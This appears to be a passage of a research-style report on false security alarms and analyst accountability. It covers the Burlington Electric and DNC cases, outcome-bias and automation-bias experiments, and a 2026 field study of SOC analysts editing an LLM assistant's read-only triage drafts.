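On December 30, 2016, the Burlington Electric Department, a city-owned utility in Vermont, told the US government that one of its laptops had contacted an internet address linked to Russian hackers. That evening the Washington Post reported that Russians had penetrated the US power grid. In August 2018 the Democratic National Committee (DNC) told the FBI that someone was preparing to steal passwords to its voter database. The supposed attackers were working for the Democratic Party's Michigan branch, which was testing its staff.

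Burlington's alert came from a list of suspicious addresses and involved no machine learning. A machine-learning tool raised the DNC alert, and a researcher investigated it before anyone told the party.

### A Yahoo mailbox and a government list

On December 29, 2016, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the FBI published a report on a Russian hacking campaign they called Grizzly Steppe. The report listed indicators of compromise, which are technical clues, such as internet addresses, that may point to an intruder. DHS alerted Burlington Electric and 3,300 other utilities, according to Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper.

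Burlington's general manager, Neale Lunderville, described what happened next in *Hear the 'Hacked' Vermont Utility Manager In His Own Words* (Hackett, 2017). Staff loaded the indicators into the utility's scanning system. On Friday morning an employee went to check Yahoo email, and the system flagged a connection to one of the listed addresses. Staff immediately took the laptop off the network and alerted federal authorities.

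The match showed only that the laptop had contacted a listed address. It could not show that the laptop contained malware, that an intruder controlled it or that Russia was involved. The laptop was also on the business network, separate from the systems that control the grid, so even a real infection would not have meant that hackers had penetrated the grid.

Many of the listed addresses were poor evidence of hacking. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Vermont utility apparently not a target of Russian hacking*, a reprint of the Post's follow-up story, reports that at least 30% were commonly used sites, such as servers run by Amazon and Yahoo. The government's report cautioned that some of the traffic might be legitimate. Robert Lee, chief executive of the industrial security firm Dragos, said that every customer of his who ran the indicators got alerts and that "all the alerts were bad" (Abdollah,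 2017, *Cyber experts report 'chasing ghosts' after US warning*).

It remains unclear whether the laptop was clean. According to the Post's follow-up, investigators found that it contained Neutrino, a package of tools that criminals use to deliver malware, which had no apparent link to Grizzly Steppe. At a later forum covered by WAMC, a public radio station, Lunderville said investigators "found nothing". Jennifer Vander Veer, the FBI agent on the case, said only that the Russians had not hacked the utility. If Neutrino was there, the false alarm about Russia happened to lead investigators to an unrelated problem.

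### From a routine report to a national scare

Vander Veer had read Burlington's report, decided it was not an emergency and planned a visit for the following week. At 7:55 that evening the Post published its story, citing unnamed US officials. Lunderville told the forum he thought the utility's report had reached the White House, where a senior official misunderstood it. The Post refused to name its source, but its follow-up acknowledged that authorities had leaked information about the utility without having all the facts.

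Lunderville also blamed the Post for not checking the story with Burlington Electric first. Connecticut Public's *Botched Washington Post Report Launches Burlington Electric Into National Spotlight* (2017) reports his claim that the newspaper first tried to contact the utility ten minutes after publication. A Post executive replied that the first version of the story had mentioned attempts to reach both of Vermont's main utilities. An archived copy of that version mentions no such attempts.

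Burlington Electric Department (2016) added to the confusion by saying in its first statement, issued at 9:27 p.m., that it had "detected the malware" on a laptop, although it had detected only a connection. Over the weekend it changed the wording to "suspicious Internet traffic". The Post had published its story before the first statement, so the original wording did not start the scare, but it seemed to confirm an infection. The Post's correction withdrew the claim about the grid but still described the laptop as "hacked", as iMediaEthics' *U.S. Electric Grid not penetrated by Russian hackers, WashPost posts Editor's note* shows.

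Hardly anyone blamed the staff who had reported the match. A US official told the Post that the company "did what it was supposed to do". Lee agreed, telling Archer News in *The Vermont non-hack* that the government should never have released its report in that condition. A cybersecurity specialist at Norwich University came closest to criticizing the utility's staff, telling Seven Days that nobody should have been using a Yahoo account on that laptop.

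One state official, Vermont public service commissioner Chris Recchia, did get into trouble for initially playing the story down in comments to the press. Records obtained by Seven Days show that the governor's administration warned him to stop talking, and he later apologized. The governor had responded to the false report by calling Vladimir Putin "one of the world's leading thugs".

Most of the recorded burden was staff time. Burlington's spokesman estimated that Lunderville gave about 50 interviews in the following week. Employees worked through the New Year holiday, and the whole effort took eight days, according to Archer News. The utility also brought in a digital forensics expert from Champlain College, and several agencies examined the laptop. None of the accounts gives a total cost in dollars.

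The damage to trust is harder to measure, and the accounts contain no figures on whether other utilities reported less afterward. Some officials worried that companies, fearing leaks, would stop sharing information with the government. Ron Fabela, an analyst at Dragos, summarized the lesson other utilities might draw: "If we can't validate, then ignore. If we must execute, don't report." Lunderville, however, told Sobczak (2017), in *Utility at center of hacking hype won't 'pull back' from government*, that utilities needed federal intelligence and would keep exchanging information.

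### The copy of the DNC's login page

Russian hackers had broken into the DNC in 2016, and two years later the party was preparing for midterm elections. Its voter database, VoteBuilder, held information on tens of millions of Americans. Late on August 20, 2018, Lookout, a mobile security company, discovered what looked like a phishing site, a fake login page built to steal passwords.

According to Lookout's timeline (2018), the company's machine learning software rated the site's web address "high risk" less than 30 minutes after the site went live. The software's role ended when it sent the address to researchers. Jeremy Richards, who had developed the software, found only a welcome page. He kept watching because of the software's confidence, and an hour later a login screen appeared. Within another half hour, the site had become a convincing copy of the VoteBuilder login page.

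The software could not identify what the page was imitating, according to Gizmodo's *How That Fake DNC 'Hack' Got Shut Down so Fast*. Lookout had trained it to monitor more than 40 brands, but VoteBuilder was not one of them, so Richards had to work out the target himself. The automated verdict therefore gave him a reason to keep watching a page that looked harmless, but the evidence that persuaded the DNC came from his own investigation.

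Lookout's software correctly identified a page designed to collect passwords under false pretenses, but it could not detect that the people behind the page were running a test. The verdict was therefore wrong only if it was supposed to predict a real attack. The case resembles the benign triggers that Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees described. A single case is little evidence of how often the software was right.

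### How the security chief defended calling the FBI

Lookout and DigitalOcean, the company hosting the site, alerted Bob Lord, the DNC's chief security officer, early on Tuesday. Lord said the DNC and NGP VAN, its VoteBuilder contractor, had agreed that they were looking at a nearly complete phishing attempt (Barrow, 2018, *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test*). DigitalOcean took the site down before anyone sent out a link to it, and the DNC contacted the FBI. The DNC announced an attempted hack on Wednesday, then said late that night that it had been an unauthorized test.

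In The New York Times' *Attempted Hacking of Voter Database Was a False Alarm, Democratic Party Says* (2018), Lord gave two main reasons for the decision. The page closely resembled the work of real hackers and had no educational features that would have marked it as a test. The DNC's incident response plan also required it to notify law enforcement of a hacking attempt.

The second reason is stronger than the first. Lookout found the page while its makers were still building it, so they might have added the educational features later. But a page without those features was much more likely to be an attack than a page with them, and neither the DNC nor NGP VAN knew of any test. Mike Murray, Lookout's head of security intelligence, compared the response to sending fire trucks, since firefighters find out that an alarm is false only when they arrive.

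Lord conceded that "we could do a better job" and said that anyone running such a test should tell the other organizations involved. He also praised whoever had built the page. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired a contractor to run the test without telling the DNC. Its chairman, Brandon Dillon, admitted a "misstep", according to CNN.

The DNC's own response caused most of the recorded disruption. According to Vice, it locked every voter-file account dormant for more than 90 days without notifying the state parties. Some volunteers could not log in to knock on doors or make calls. Stephen Handwerk, executive director of the Louisiana Democratic Party, called this "an unforced error", and a DNC official apologized. The DNC said it would write new rules for tests by state parties. Lookout's security staff also lost time, spending most of that week explaining phishing to reporters.

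Lookout, which supplied the warning, and the DNC, which acted on it, had both treated the page as a real attack. Axios' *Feared DNC hack was actually a security test* (2018) judged them differently, calling the episode "a slight black eye" for the DNC but "a massive victory" for Lookout.

### Justified caution or defensive escalation?

The DNC had good reason to call the FBI. Even if Lord had thought there was an 80% chance of a test, the 20% chance that criminals or spies were after the voter database would have justified the call. Locking the accounts without warning is harder to defend, because the site was already down and the state parties could have told volunteers what to expect. A private message to those parties on Tuesday might also have reached someone in Michigan who knew about the test. According to Gizmodo, by the time the Michigan party understood what was happening, newspapers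 across the country were reporting a federal investigation.

Burlington had much weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that Russian hackers control one in 10,000 utility laptops. A laptop they control contacts a listed address on 90% of days, and an ordinary laptop does so on 30% of days because so many people use sites like Yahoo. A match then raises the probability of an intruder from 0.01% to only 0.03%. But if a false report costs $1,000 in staff time and a missed intruder costs $10 million, reporting is worthwhile whenever that probability exceeds about 0.01%, so the match is still worth reporting.

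Burlington could have looked up who owned the address before filing the report. That might have made an attack seem less likely, but it would not have settled the question, because DHS believed the Russians were hiding in ordinary traffic. The government had also asked utilities to look for these matches. Burlington isolated one laptop and filed what Lunderville regarded as a routine report, which was a proportionate response to limited evidence. The officials who told the Post that Russians had got into the grid had no evidence of that.

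The next utility also has to consider the chance that its report will leak. If one report in 100 leaks and a leak costs $50,000 in disruption, the expected cost of a false report rises by $500 and the threshold for reporting becomes 0.015%. The utility should still report a match with a 0.03% chance of being real. But a manager who had seen what happened to Burlington at New Year might put the chance of a leak at one in five. That would add $10,000 to the expected cost and raise the threshold to about 0.11%, so it would be sensible not to report the match.

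Neither decision looks like defensive escalation, since the evidence and the possible harm justified both, but the people involved may still have been thinking about blame. After 2016, a DNC security chief who wrongly ignored a fake login page would have had a hard time keeping his job. Lord's response plan protected him as well as the party, and Lunderville likewise said that his staff had followed "the playbook". When a procedure calls for the right decision, an outsider can't tell whether people followed it out of duty or to protect themselves from blame.

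### The false escalations that nobody reports

Burlington's case became public because someone leaked it, and the DNC's because the party announced during an election campaign that it had been attacked. A false escalation inside a SOC usually ends when a tier 2 analyst finds an innocent explanation and closes the ticket. Nobody has lost any data, so the organization has no victims to notify and no breach for a regulator to investigate. It also has little reason to publish figures that would show how many false alarms its tools produce.

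The Grizzly Steppe list produced many such cases. Jake Williams, founder of the security firm Rendition Infosec, told Abdollah about a client whose match led to a Microsoft server that collects crash data. They spent an hour on the call discussing whether anyone could trust the government's report. Williams suspected that many businesses had spent a lot of money "chasing ghosts", but he gave no figure. About a dozen Dragos customers called Lee with concerns, and the Champlain College expert heard from at least three other organizations in Vermont. The news reports name none of them. To illustrate with invented figures, if one in ten of the 3,300 utilities had a match and spent four hours on it, the total would be 1,320 hours, or 33 working weeks.

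This gap distorts any comparison with missed attacks. Comparing Capita's £14 million fine with Burlington's 50 interviews makes false escalations seem minor, but it leaves out the routine ones, which may take only minutes each but can occur on every shift. Treating Burlington as typical would overstate the harm, because hardly any false escalations attract national press coverage. The known missed attacks are unrepresentative too, because news coverage leaves out undiscovered attacks and most of those that did little harm.

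A SOC's internal records are better than the public record on false escalations, because the SOC can estimate their cost by counting them and timing the tier 2 work. It can't count its missed attacks the same way, so the public record is better on those. A ratio of costs taken from these two sources would not give a reliable escalation threshold.

The public record of blame is also incomplete. None of the accounts of Burlington or the DNC reports that anyone lost a job for raising the alarm, whereas IHiS dismissed a manager for staying silent. But an analyst who escalates too many harmless alerts is more likely to get a complaint from tier 2 or a poor performance review than a public dismissal. The IHiS reporting officer mentioned a penalty of this kind when he said that whoever sounds the alarm "may look bad", and his remark became public only because SingHealth suffered a real attack.

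## Experiments on blame, accountability and automated advice

Experimenters can test how the outcome of a decision affects people's judgment of it by writing two versions of a case that differ only in the ending, a comparison that investigators of a real breach can't make. They can also hold only some participants accountable for their decisions, then count how often each group follows incorrect automated advice. Most of the experiments below used students, and none varied blame among working SOC analysts, so applying their results to a SOC requires extrapolation.

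### The same decision with two endings

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania 15 short medical cases and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead with the operation. In one version of the case the operation succeeded, and in another the man died.

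The scale ran from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. On average, the students gave the physician 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the odds were identical. Across seven matched pairs of cases, the version with the good ending scored 0.70 higher. The outcome shifted the ratings but did not reverse them, and in 46.4% of the comparisons a student gave both versions the same rating.

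The design probably hid some of the bias, because each student saw both versions and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. A manager reviewing a missed attack has no earlier answer to repeat, since nobody had asked them to judge the decision to close the alert until the attack came to light.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome ought to affect the rating. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven had still rated the successes higher. Four of the eight wrongly believed that they had ignored the outcome. A manager may therefore sincerely promise to judge only the decision and still be influenced by the outcome.

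The experiment used a small sample of twenty students. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it online in a preregistered study of 692 people and again found that outcomes changed the ratings.

Medical cases leave room for doubt about what a good physician would have known, so Baron and Hershey also tested gambles with known odds. Forty people rated a man's choice between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, on a scale from −30 to 30. They rated choosing the gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Their ratings also depended on how the option he turned down would have turned out. They rated taking the safe $200 at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. After a missed attack, everyone can see that the rejected option, escalating the alert, might have stopped the intruder.

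Judging a decision by its outcome is sometimes reasonable. A reviewer who doesn't know what the analyst saw can reasonably treat a bad result as a sign that there were visible warning signs. Baron and Hershey ruled out this justification by telling participants that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. A SOC manager whose ticket contains only a name, a time and the word "benign" has less information than those participants did.

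A single missed attack supports only a modest conclusion about the analyst who missed it. Suppose, with invented figures, that one analyst in ten is careless, and that a careless analyst misses 60% of real attacks while a careful one misses 10%. If an analyst misses the one real attack that arrives on their shift, the probability that they are careless rises from 10% to 40%. That justifies checking the analyst's other tickets, but the analyst is still more likely to be careful than careless.

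Professionals seem to judge one another in a similar way. Baron and Hershey describe an earlier experiment in which nurses read about a colleague who had, for example, left a bed rail down. The nurses held the colleague more responsible if the patient fell out of bed than if nothing happened. Nurses judging a colleague is closer to a workplace review than students rating physicians is, but the result is weaker evidence of bias. "Responsible" can mean deserving of punishment, and there are arguments for punishing people more when they do more harm. The nurses may also have inferred from the fall that the patient had been restless, which the colleague should have noticed.

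### Credit for a test that could not help

In their second experiment, Baron and Hershey described a woman with a 5% chance of having a curable cancer. She and her physician had agreed not to treat it immediately unless the probability reached 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients.

The X-ray could not change the right decision. Of 1,000 such women, 50 would have cancer and 40 of those would test positive, as would 190 of the 950 healthy women. A woman who tested positive would therefore have a 40 in 230 chance of cancer, or about 17%, which is still below the agreed 20% threshold. Since the test had costs and risks, the physician should have skipped it. The 41 participants disagreed, as their average ratings on the scale from −30 to 30 show.

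| Physician's decision | Patient had cancer | Patient had no cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Order the X-ray, which is negative | 11.2 | 16.8 |
| Skip the X-ray | −9.3 | −1.0 |

Outcome bias appears in both rows, but it is smaller than the difference between them. When the cancer was missed, a physician who had ordered the useless test scored 20.5 points higher than one who had correctly skipped it. The physician who skipped the test scored slightly below zero even when the patient was healthy. A later experiment with 29 people produced a similar pattern.

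The participants may have thought the test worthwhile because they had not done the arithmetic, but a manager reviewing a ticket is unlikely to do it either. Two analysts might close identical alerts in different ways. One sees that no available log could raise the probability of an attack above the escalation threshold, and closes the alert at once. The other first runs and records three searches that could not have changed the decision. If managers judge as these participants did, the second analyst is much less likely to be blamed when the alert proves real. Fear of blame could then lead analysts to run searches that look conscientious but catch no additional attacks, while other alerts wait.

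In the same later experiment, raters predicted each physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. A bad outcome lowered these predictions less consistently. The largest drop, from 77.8 to 66.2, was for heart surgery with uncertain odds. The other differences were under three points, and in one of the six pairs the physician with the bad outcome scored slightly higher. This is mildly reassuring for an analyst whose employer is deciding whether to dismiss them rather than grading a single ticket, though the raters saw only one decision by each physician.

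### Accountability when the aid is wrong

Those experiments concern the person who assigns blame. In others, participants operate a system themselves, and researchers observe whether expecting to answer for their performance makes them check an automated aid. A useful baseline is how often people follow the aid when it is wrong and nobody has made them accountable.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka had 80 undergraduates perform a simplified flying task on a computer, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate, so anyone who noticed that the aid conflicted with them should have gone against it.

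The aid made six recommendations that the gauges or map contradicted. Participants followed 3.92 of them on average. Only one participant followed none, while 23.1% followed all six. The aid also failed to flag six other events that needed a response. Participants with the aid missed 2.44 of these events on average, compared with 0.18 for those who monitored the instruments without it.

Overrating the aid doesn't explain this well, because participants thought it was right about 82% of the time when it was actually right 94% of the time. They still followed it, even with an infallible gauge on the same screen. Perhaps the joystick task, which needed constant attention, left them too little time to look at the gauge. If so, warning SOC analysts that their tool makes mistakes will do little for those who are too busy to check it.

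The group with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 out of 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the group without it. An employer could sensibly install such an aid knowing that it would cause new mistakes. Treating each of those mistakes as the operator's personal failing would then be awkward.

The two kinds of error have rough equivalents in a SOC. Following a bad recommendation resembles escalating a harmless alert because the tool labeled it malicious. Missing an event that the aid did not flag resembles overlooking an attack that set off no alert, and perhaps also closing a real alert because the tool labeled it benign. The main difference is that the students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge, while a SOC analyst has only logs that may be incomplete and take minutes to check. Security analysts also know far more about their work than a student knows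 about a flying task learned an hour earlier.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, accountability reduced errors among 52 undergraduates doing a simulated combat task. They identified friends and enemies with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. As in a SOC, both kinds of mistake were serious, because a participant could fire on an ally or let an enemy through. Participants with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among participants who were made accountable. The experiment had two levels of reliability and two of accountability, so equal groups would have had only 13 people each, and the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

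In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits fly simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. The researchers found afterward that pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, regardless of what the experimenters had told them.

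The pilots who felt answerable may just have been more conscientious, which could explain both why they felt that way and why they checked the instruments, without either causing the other. Mosier and colleagues noticed the pattern only when they looked back through their data, so it is worth testing in another experiment before employers adopt policies to encourage the feeling.

The results for students and pilots may conflict because the two groups differed in how accountable they already were. Students in a laboratory normally answer to nobody, so being told to justify a decision is a real change for them. Airline pilots already answer to a crew and can lose their licenses, so an experimenter's demand adds little. SOC analysts, whose names are on every ticket, are probably more like the pilots in this respect. A manager who announces after a missed attack that analysts will "be held accountable"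 may be telling them something they already know.

### Answering for the result or for the method

People can be held accountable for the result of a decision (outcome accountability) or for how they reached it (process accountability). Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, define the pure form of each as paying minimal attention to the other, and point out that most organizations mix them. A SOC leans toward outcome accountability if it disciplines whoever closed a real alert, and toward process accountability if it checks whether the analyst looked at the right logs.

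In laboratory studies, process accountability, where people answer for how they decide, mostly works better than outcome accountability, where they answer for the result. In the studies that Patil and colleagues review, process accountability made people less likely to persist with failing investments, improved their probability estimates and led them to search more thoroughly for information. One proposed reason is that it causes less stress, because people know how to avoid blame even when a sound decision turns out badly.

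Luck plays a large part in triage results. Suppose two equally careful analysts each close 1,000 alerts a year, and each alert has a 0.05% chance of being real. Each analyst then has about a 39% chance of missing at least one attack during the year. An employer who punishes every missed attack will quite often punish one analyst and commend the other for identical work, and neither will learn from it how to make better decisions.

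Advocates of outcome accountability, however, argue that people who answer only for their method follow the approved steps and then use them as an excuse. Pressure for results may push them to find a better method. Patil and colleagues cite an experiment in which people accountable for accuracy were less inclined to use a decision rule the experimenters had given them and looked for ways to outperform it. Another study found that outcome accountability hurt performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that required people to take in a whole pattern at once.

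Both results are relevant to automated verdicts. An analyst who must be right has a reason to look beyond the tool. This helps when the tool is poor but does harm when the tool is better than the analyst. Some alerts can be triaged by checking one fact, such as whether a server belongs to a colleague's web crawler, while others require the analyst to notice that several unremarkable events fit together. If the laboratory result carries over to triage, the better kind of accountability could differ between alerts in the same queue.

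Patil and colleagues are skeptical of the evidence for process accountability, although it comes from their own field. In most experiments, participants under process accountability did not know which methods their evaluators considered good, so they thought harder to find a method that would stand up to any objection. But employees usually know which method their employer approves of, and they can follow it without thinking, even when it is bad.

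Experimenters may also have treated participants under process accountability with more respect, which could explain some of its apparent benefit. These participants typically expected an interview about how they had reached their decisions, which suggests that someone was interested in their reasoning. Those under outcome accountability sometimes got only a bonus for correct answers. Two reviews of the same ticket may therefore affect an analyst differently if one begins with "help us to understand why you see things as you do" and the other orders the analyst to justify closing it.

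SOCs often have playbooks that set out the steps for each type of alert, which is the condition that worries Patil and colleagues. If the playbook tells analysts to check the one log that would reveal the attack, holding them to the playbook should help. If it doesn't, process accountability gives them a reason to complete the listed steps and stop. Some participants rewarded a useless X-ray, which suggests that a reviewer might not notice whether the listed steps were useful.

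### When people think harder and when they protect themselves

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research to identify when accountability weakens a bias, when it has no effect and when it makes the bias worse. They also asked whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say they think. This distinction matters in a SOC because a manager who makes closure notes mandatory will get longer notes whether or not analysts make better decisions.

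Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who worked on both reviews, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He said accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and don't feel pressed to justify something they have already said or done. He called this "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience."

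When people know what their audience wants to hear, the easiest course is to say it, but when they don't, they have to anticipate objections from several directions, so they examine their own reasoning before anyone else does. Once they have committed to a decision, they no longer examine their reasoning in this way, because they put their effort into defending the decision instead of making it.

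An inquiry into a missed attack fails the timing condition by definition, because the analyst closed the alert months earlier and can now only defend that decision. The inquiry might still influence later decisions, but the analyst's colleagues already know what the audience wants. It wants escalations after a publicized dismissal and closed tickets under a closure target. Knowing the audience's preference encourages people to conform rather than think.

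If the head of the SOC chose the tool and often praises it, analysts don't have to explain why they agree with its verdicts. They would then follow the tool for social reasons, even if they privately rated it no higher than Skitka's students rated their aid.

Experienced staff can be swayed by an audience's preferences. *Do the Right Thing* used account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. It reports that accountability did not always make them stress the most accurate information, and could also lead them to stress what was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to. An analyst may answer at once to a manager, a tier 2 team and a paying customer, who are unlikely to want the same thing.

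Intelligence analysts, much like SOC analysts, look for rare threats in a mass of harmless material. Critics blamed US agencies for failing to predict the attacks of September 11, 2001, and for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) warns that demands for "greater accountability" will not cure such failures by themselves, and recommends testing any new system in controlled field trials. A SOC could run one fairly cheaply by introducing a new form of review on some shifts before others and planting known attacks in everyone's queue.

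### Blame for following and for overriding

The invented penalties used earlier were based on the assumption that an analyst who misses an attack is penalized more for overriding a malicious verdict than for following a benign one. None of the experiments described so far tests this assumption. Baron and Hershey varied the outcome but gave their physicians no automated advice, while the studies of automation counted errors without asking anyone to judge the people who made them.

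*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), a research summary from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that advice from an AI system makes its user seem less responsible for a racially biased decision. A benign verdict might similarly reduce the blame on an analyst who follows it and misses an attack. But racial discrimination is a moral wrong, whereas a missed attack is usually a failure of skill or attention, so people may judge the two differently.

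The other half, that overriding a correct warning attracts additional blame, is a plausible extension of Baron and Hershey's work. They suggest that a bad outcome draws attention to the arguments against the decision. Participants gave those arguments more weight after a bad outcome in some of their cases, but not all. A verdict that an alert is malicious is an argument against closing it, but their results don't show how much extra blame overriding that verdict would bring.

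A direct test would give people the same missed attack with the same evidence and change only the tool's verdict. It would also need a version with no tool, to show whether any difference in blame arises because following the tool protects the analyst or because overriding it exposes the analyst to more blame than usual.

Less blame for agreeing with the tool and more blame for disagreeing with it would have opposite effects on the queue. If the harm of a false escalation is 1, as before, and the analyst's penalty for missing an attack without a tool is 20, the analyst escalates when the probability of an attack is above about 4.8%. If agreeing with a benign verdict cuts this penalty to 4, the threshold rises to 20% and the analyst closes more real attacks. If disagreeing with a malicious verdict raises the penalty to 99, the threshold falls to 1% and tier 2 gets more false alarms. A manager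 who knew only that overriding attracts more blame than following could not tell which of these problems to expect.

The people judging the analyst should also know how often the tool is wrong. If a tool calls 1,000 alerts malicious and only ten are real, an analyst who closes 900 of them, including one real one, is right 899 times. An investigator who starts from the breach finds a correct warning and the name of the person who dismissed it. Unlike an outsider reading about one case, an employer can look up the other 899 tickets, which make the dismissal look much more reasonable.

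### A triage study without analysts

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) compares three ways of showing analysts a machine-learning verdict, but no analysts took part. The researchers trained two standard models on a public collection of network traffic, treated each record in the test set as an alert, and used a fixed rule in place of an analyst.

In the baseline, the simulated analyst escalated whenever the model gave at least a 50% probability of an attack. The "misaligned" version used a 70% threshold, meant to represent someone who acts only on high confidence. In the "aligned" version, the researchers first corrected the model's probabilities to better match how often attacks occurred, then set the threshold at 9.1%, which follows from treating a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

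| Model | Rule | Missed attacks | False escalations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

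The aligned rule cut the cost to about a sixth of the baseline for one model and a fifteenth for the other. These reductions are large, but smaller than the "orders of magnitude" in the paper's abstract. The misaligned rule was clearly harmful only with logistic regression. With the random forest, it missed 109 more attacks than the baseline, but its overall cost was slightly lower.

The aligned version also has a safety rule that escalates any alert whose prediction is very uncertain, meaning a probability between 45% and 55%, even if that is below the escalation threshold. Because the threshold was 9.1%, all such alerts were already far above it and the rule had no effect. The savings came from the corrected probabilities and the lower threshold.

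The simulation shows the value of a sensible threshold if everyone obeys it, but it doesn't test whether analysts would. The 70% bar is the researchers' guess at how people respond to a raw confidence score. An analyst who gets complaints about false escalations might see "9.1%: escalate" on the screen and close the alert anyway. The data is also unlike a real queue, because it contains at least 32,490 attack records, whereas NCSA had three successful attacks in over a year and a half.

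The paper proposes a follow-up study with 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners, but leaves it for future work, citing limited resources and the need for ethical review. Each participant would triage the same alerts under all three displays without being told whether their answers were right. The study would show how the display affects their decisions, but not how they decide when a wrong answer could get them fired, because wrong answers in the study would have no consequences for them.

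## Signing for an AI system's draft: studies of security analysts in 2026

Between April and July 2026, six analysts at a large university closed 108 tickets with the help of an AI system that had already investigated each alert and drafted a report on it. They could keep, change or discard the draft, but they filed the result under their own names. Banstola and colleagues describe what the analysts did in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, published that September. The participants were working analysts handling real alerts, unlike the students and pilots in the automation experiments.

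Two of the researchers, both doctoral students, had joined the SOC as tier 1 analysts for the 14-month study. They saw that analysts spent much of a shift copying addresses from one tool into another, so they built a system called the Companion to do this. An analyst gives it a ticket number. A large language model then checks the reputation of the outside address, finds which campus machine contacted it, traces that machine to a person, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. The Companion can read data but can't close a ticket or block anything, so its mistakes do harm only if an analyst accepts them.

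Banstola and colleagues wrote that a human analyst must close the ticket and "bear the responsibility", even if the AI supplied wrong information. The SOC's managers gave access to the AI only to more experienced analysts, who had worked there for at least six months and were more likely to notice errors. Three of the six analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets.

### What the analysts kept and what they deleted

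Analysts reused some or all of the draft text on 98 tickets (91%) and filed it almost word for word on 35 of these. They kept the draft's verdict on only 72 tickets (67%) and its recommendation on 74 (69%). The table, calculated from the published counts, shows where analysts changed the verdict.

| Companion's verdict | Filed as benign | Filed as uncertain | Filed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
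| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 tickets) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 tickets) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts lowered 34 verdicts and raised two. They accepted every benign verdict.

Analysts deleted the recommended action on 34 tickets and filed reports that recommended none. The 69% of recommendations they kept overstates how persuasive the Companion was, because 38 of its drafts called the alert benign and recommended no action, so analysts had nothing to delete. Of the 70 drafts that did recommend an action, analysts kept the recommendation in 36, or 51%. In two cases they deleted an action because someone had already taken it. The researchers saw no analyst add an action or recommend a stronger one.

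On 26 tickets, analysts removed the Companion's statement of uncertainty and filed the alert as benign. Later readers of these reports will see a firm conclusion and an analyst's name, with no sign that the system that gathered the evidence had reported uncertainty. Only the researchers could read the logs that preserve the original drafts, so a manager reviewing an override would find the original alert but no AI warning. The earlier argument that overriding attracts more blame than following depends on that warning staying on record. If a SOC stored each draft beside the final report, its analysts might override fewer verdicts.

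### Seven outright conflicts

On seven tickets, the Companion's verdict was malicious and the analyst filed the alert as benign. One of these verdicts was a clear AI error. A Windows computer had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their own internet address. Some password-stealing malware also contacts such sites. The alert linked to a sample of this malware as background, and the Companion reported the sample as though it had been found on the computer, even though the Companion's own draft included the finding that no matching activity had appeared there.

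The other six were judgment calls. Five depended on how much weight to give an outside address's clean reputation when its traffic had matched a rule for malicious activity. In four of those five, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, which came from large cloud providers such as Amazon and Google. The Companion rated it malicious, but the analyst filed it as benign because nothing had got through.

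In those four cases, the disagreement was mostly about whether a failed attempt counts as an attack. The response manager in the SingHealth case had also discounted failed attempts, and the later inquiry wanted them reported. The university's analysts had more reason to discount them, since a firewall had stopped this traffic before it reached anything. But "benign" is an odd label for it, and anyone counting attempted attacks from these tickets would count too few.

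### Why screenshots changed the analysts' minds

In the first four weeks, the analysts took only three tickets to the Companion. Its drafts reported the results of each lookup as accurate text, but analysts were unwilling to file it, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. In late May the researchers made the Companion attach a screenshot of each page it had consulted. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 95 of the next 105 tickets. The share of the SOC's tickets that went through the Companion rose from almost nothing to 47.9% over the last four weeks of the record.

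A language model can invent a sentence about what a lookup returned. This one worked only with text and could not produce an image, so a screenshot was good evidence that the lookup had happened and of what it had returned. An analyst could check the screenshot at a glance. It also gives the analyst some protection if the alert later proves real, because it shows what the analyst had to go on, whereas a pasted sentence may show only that the analyst believed the AI.

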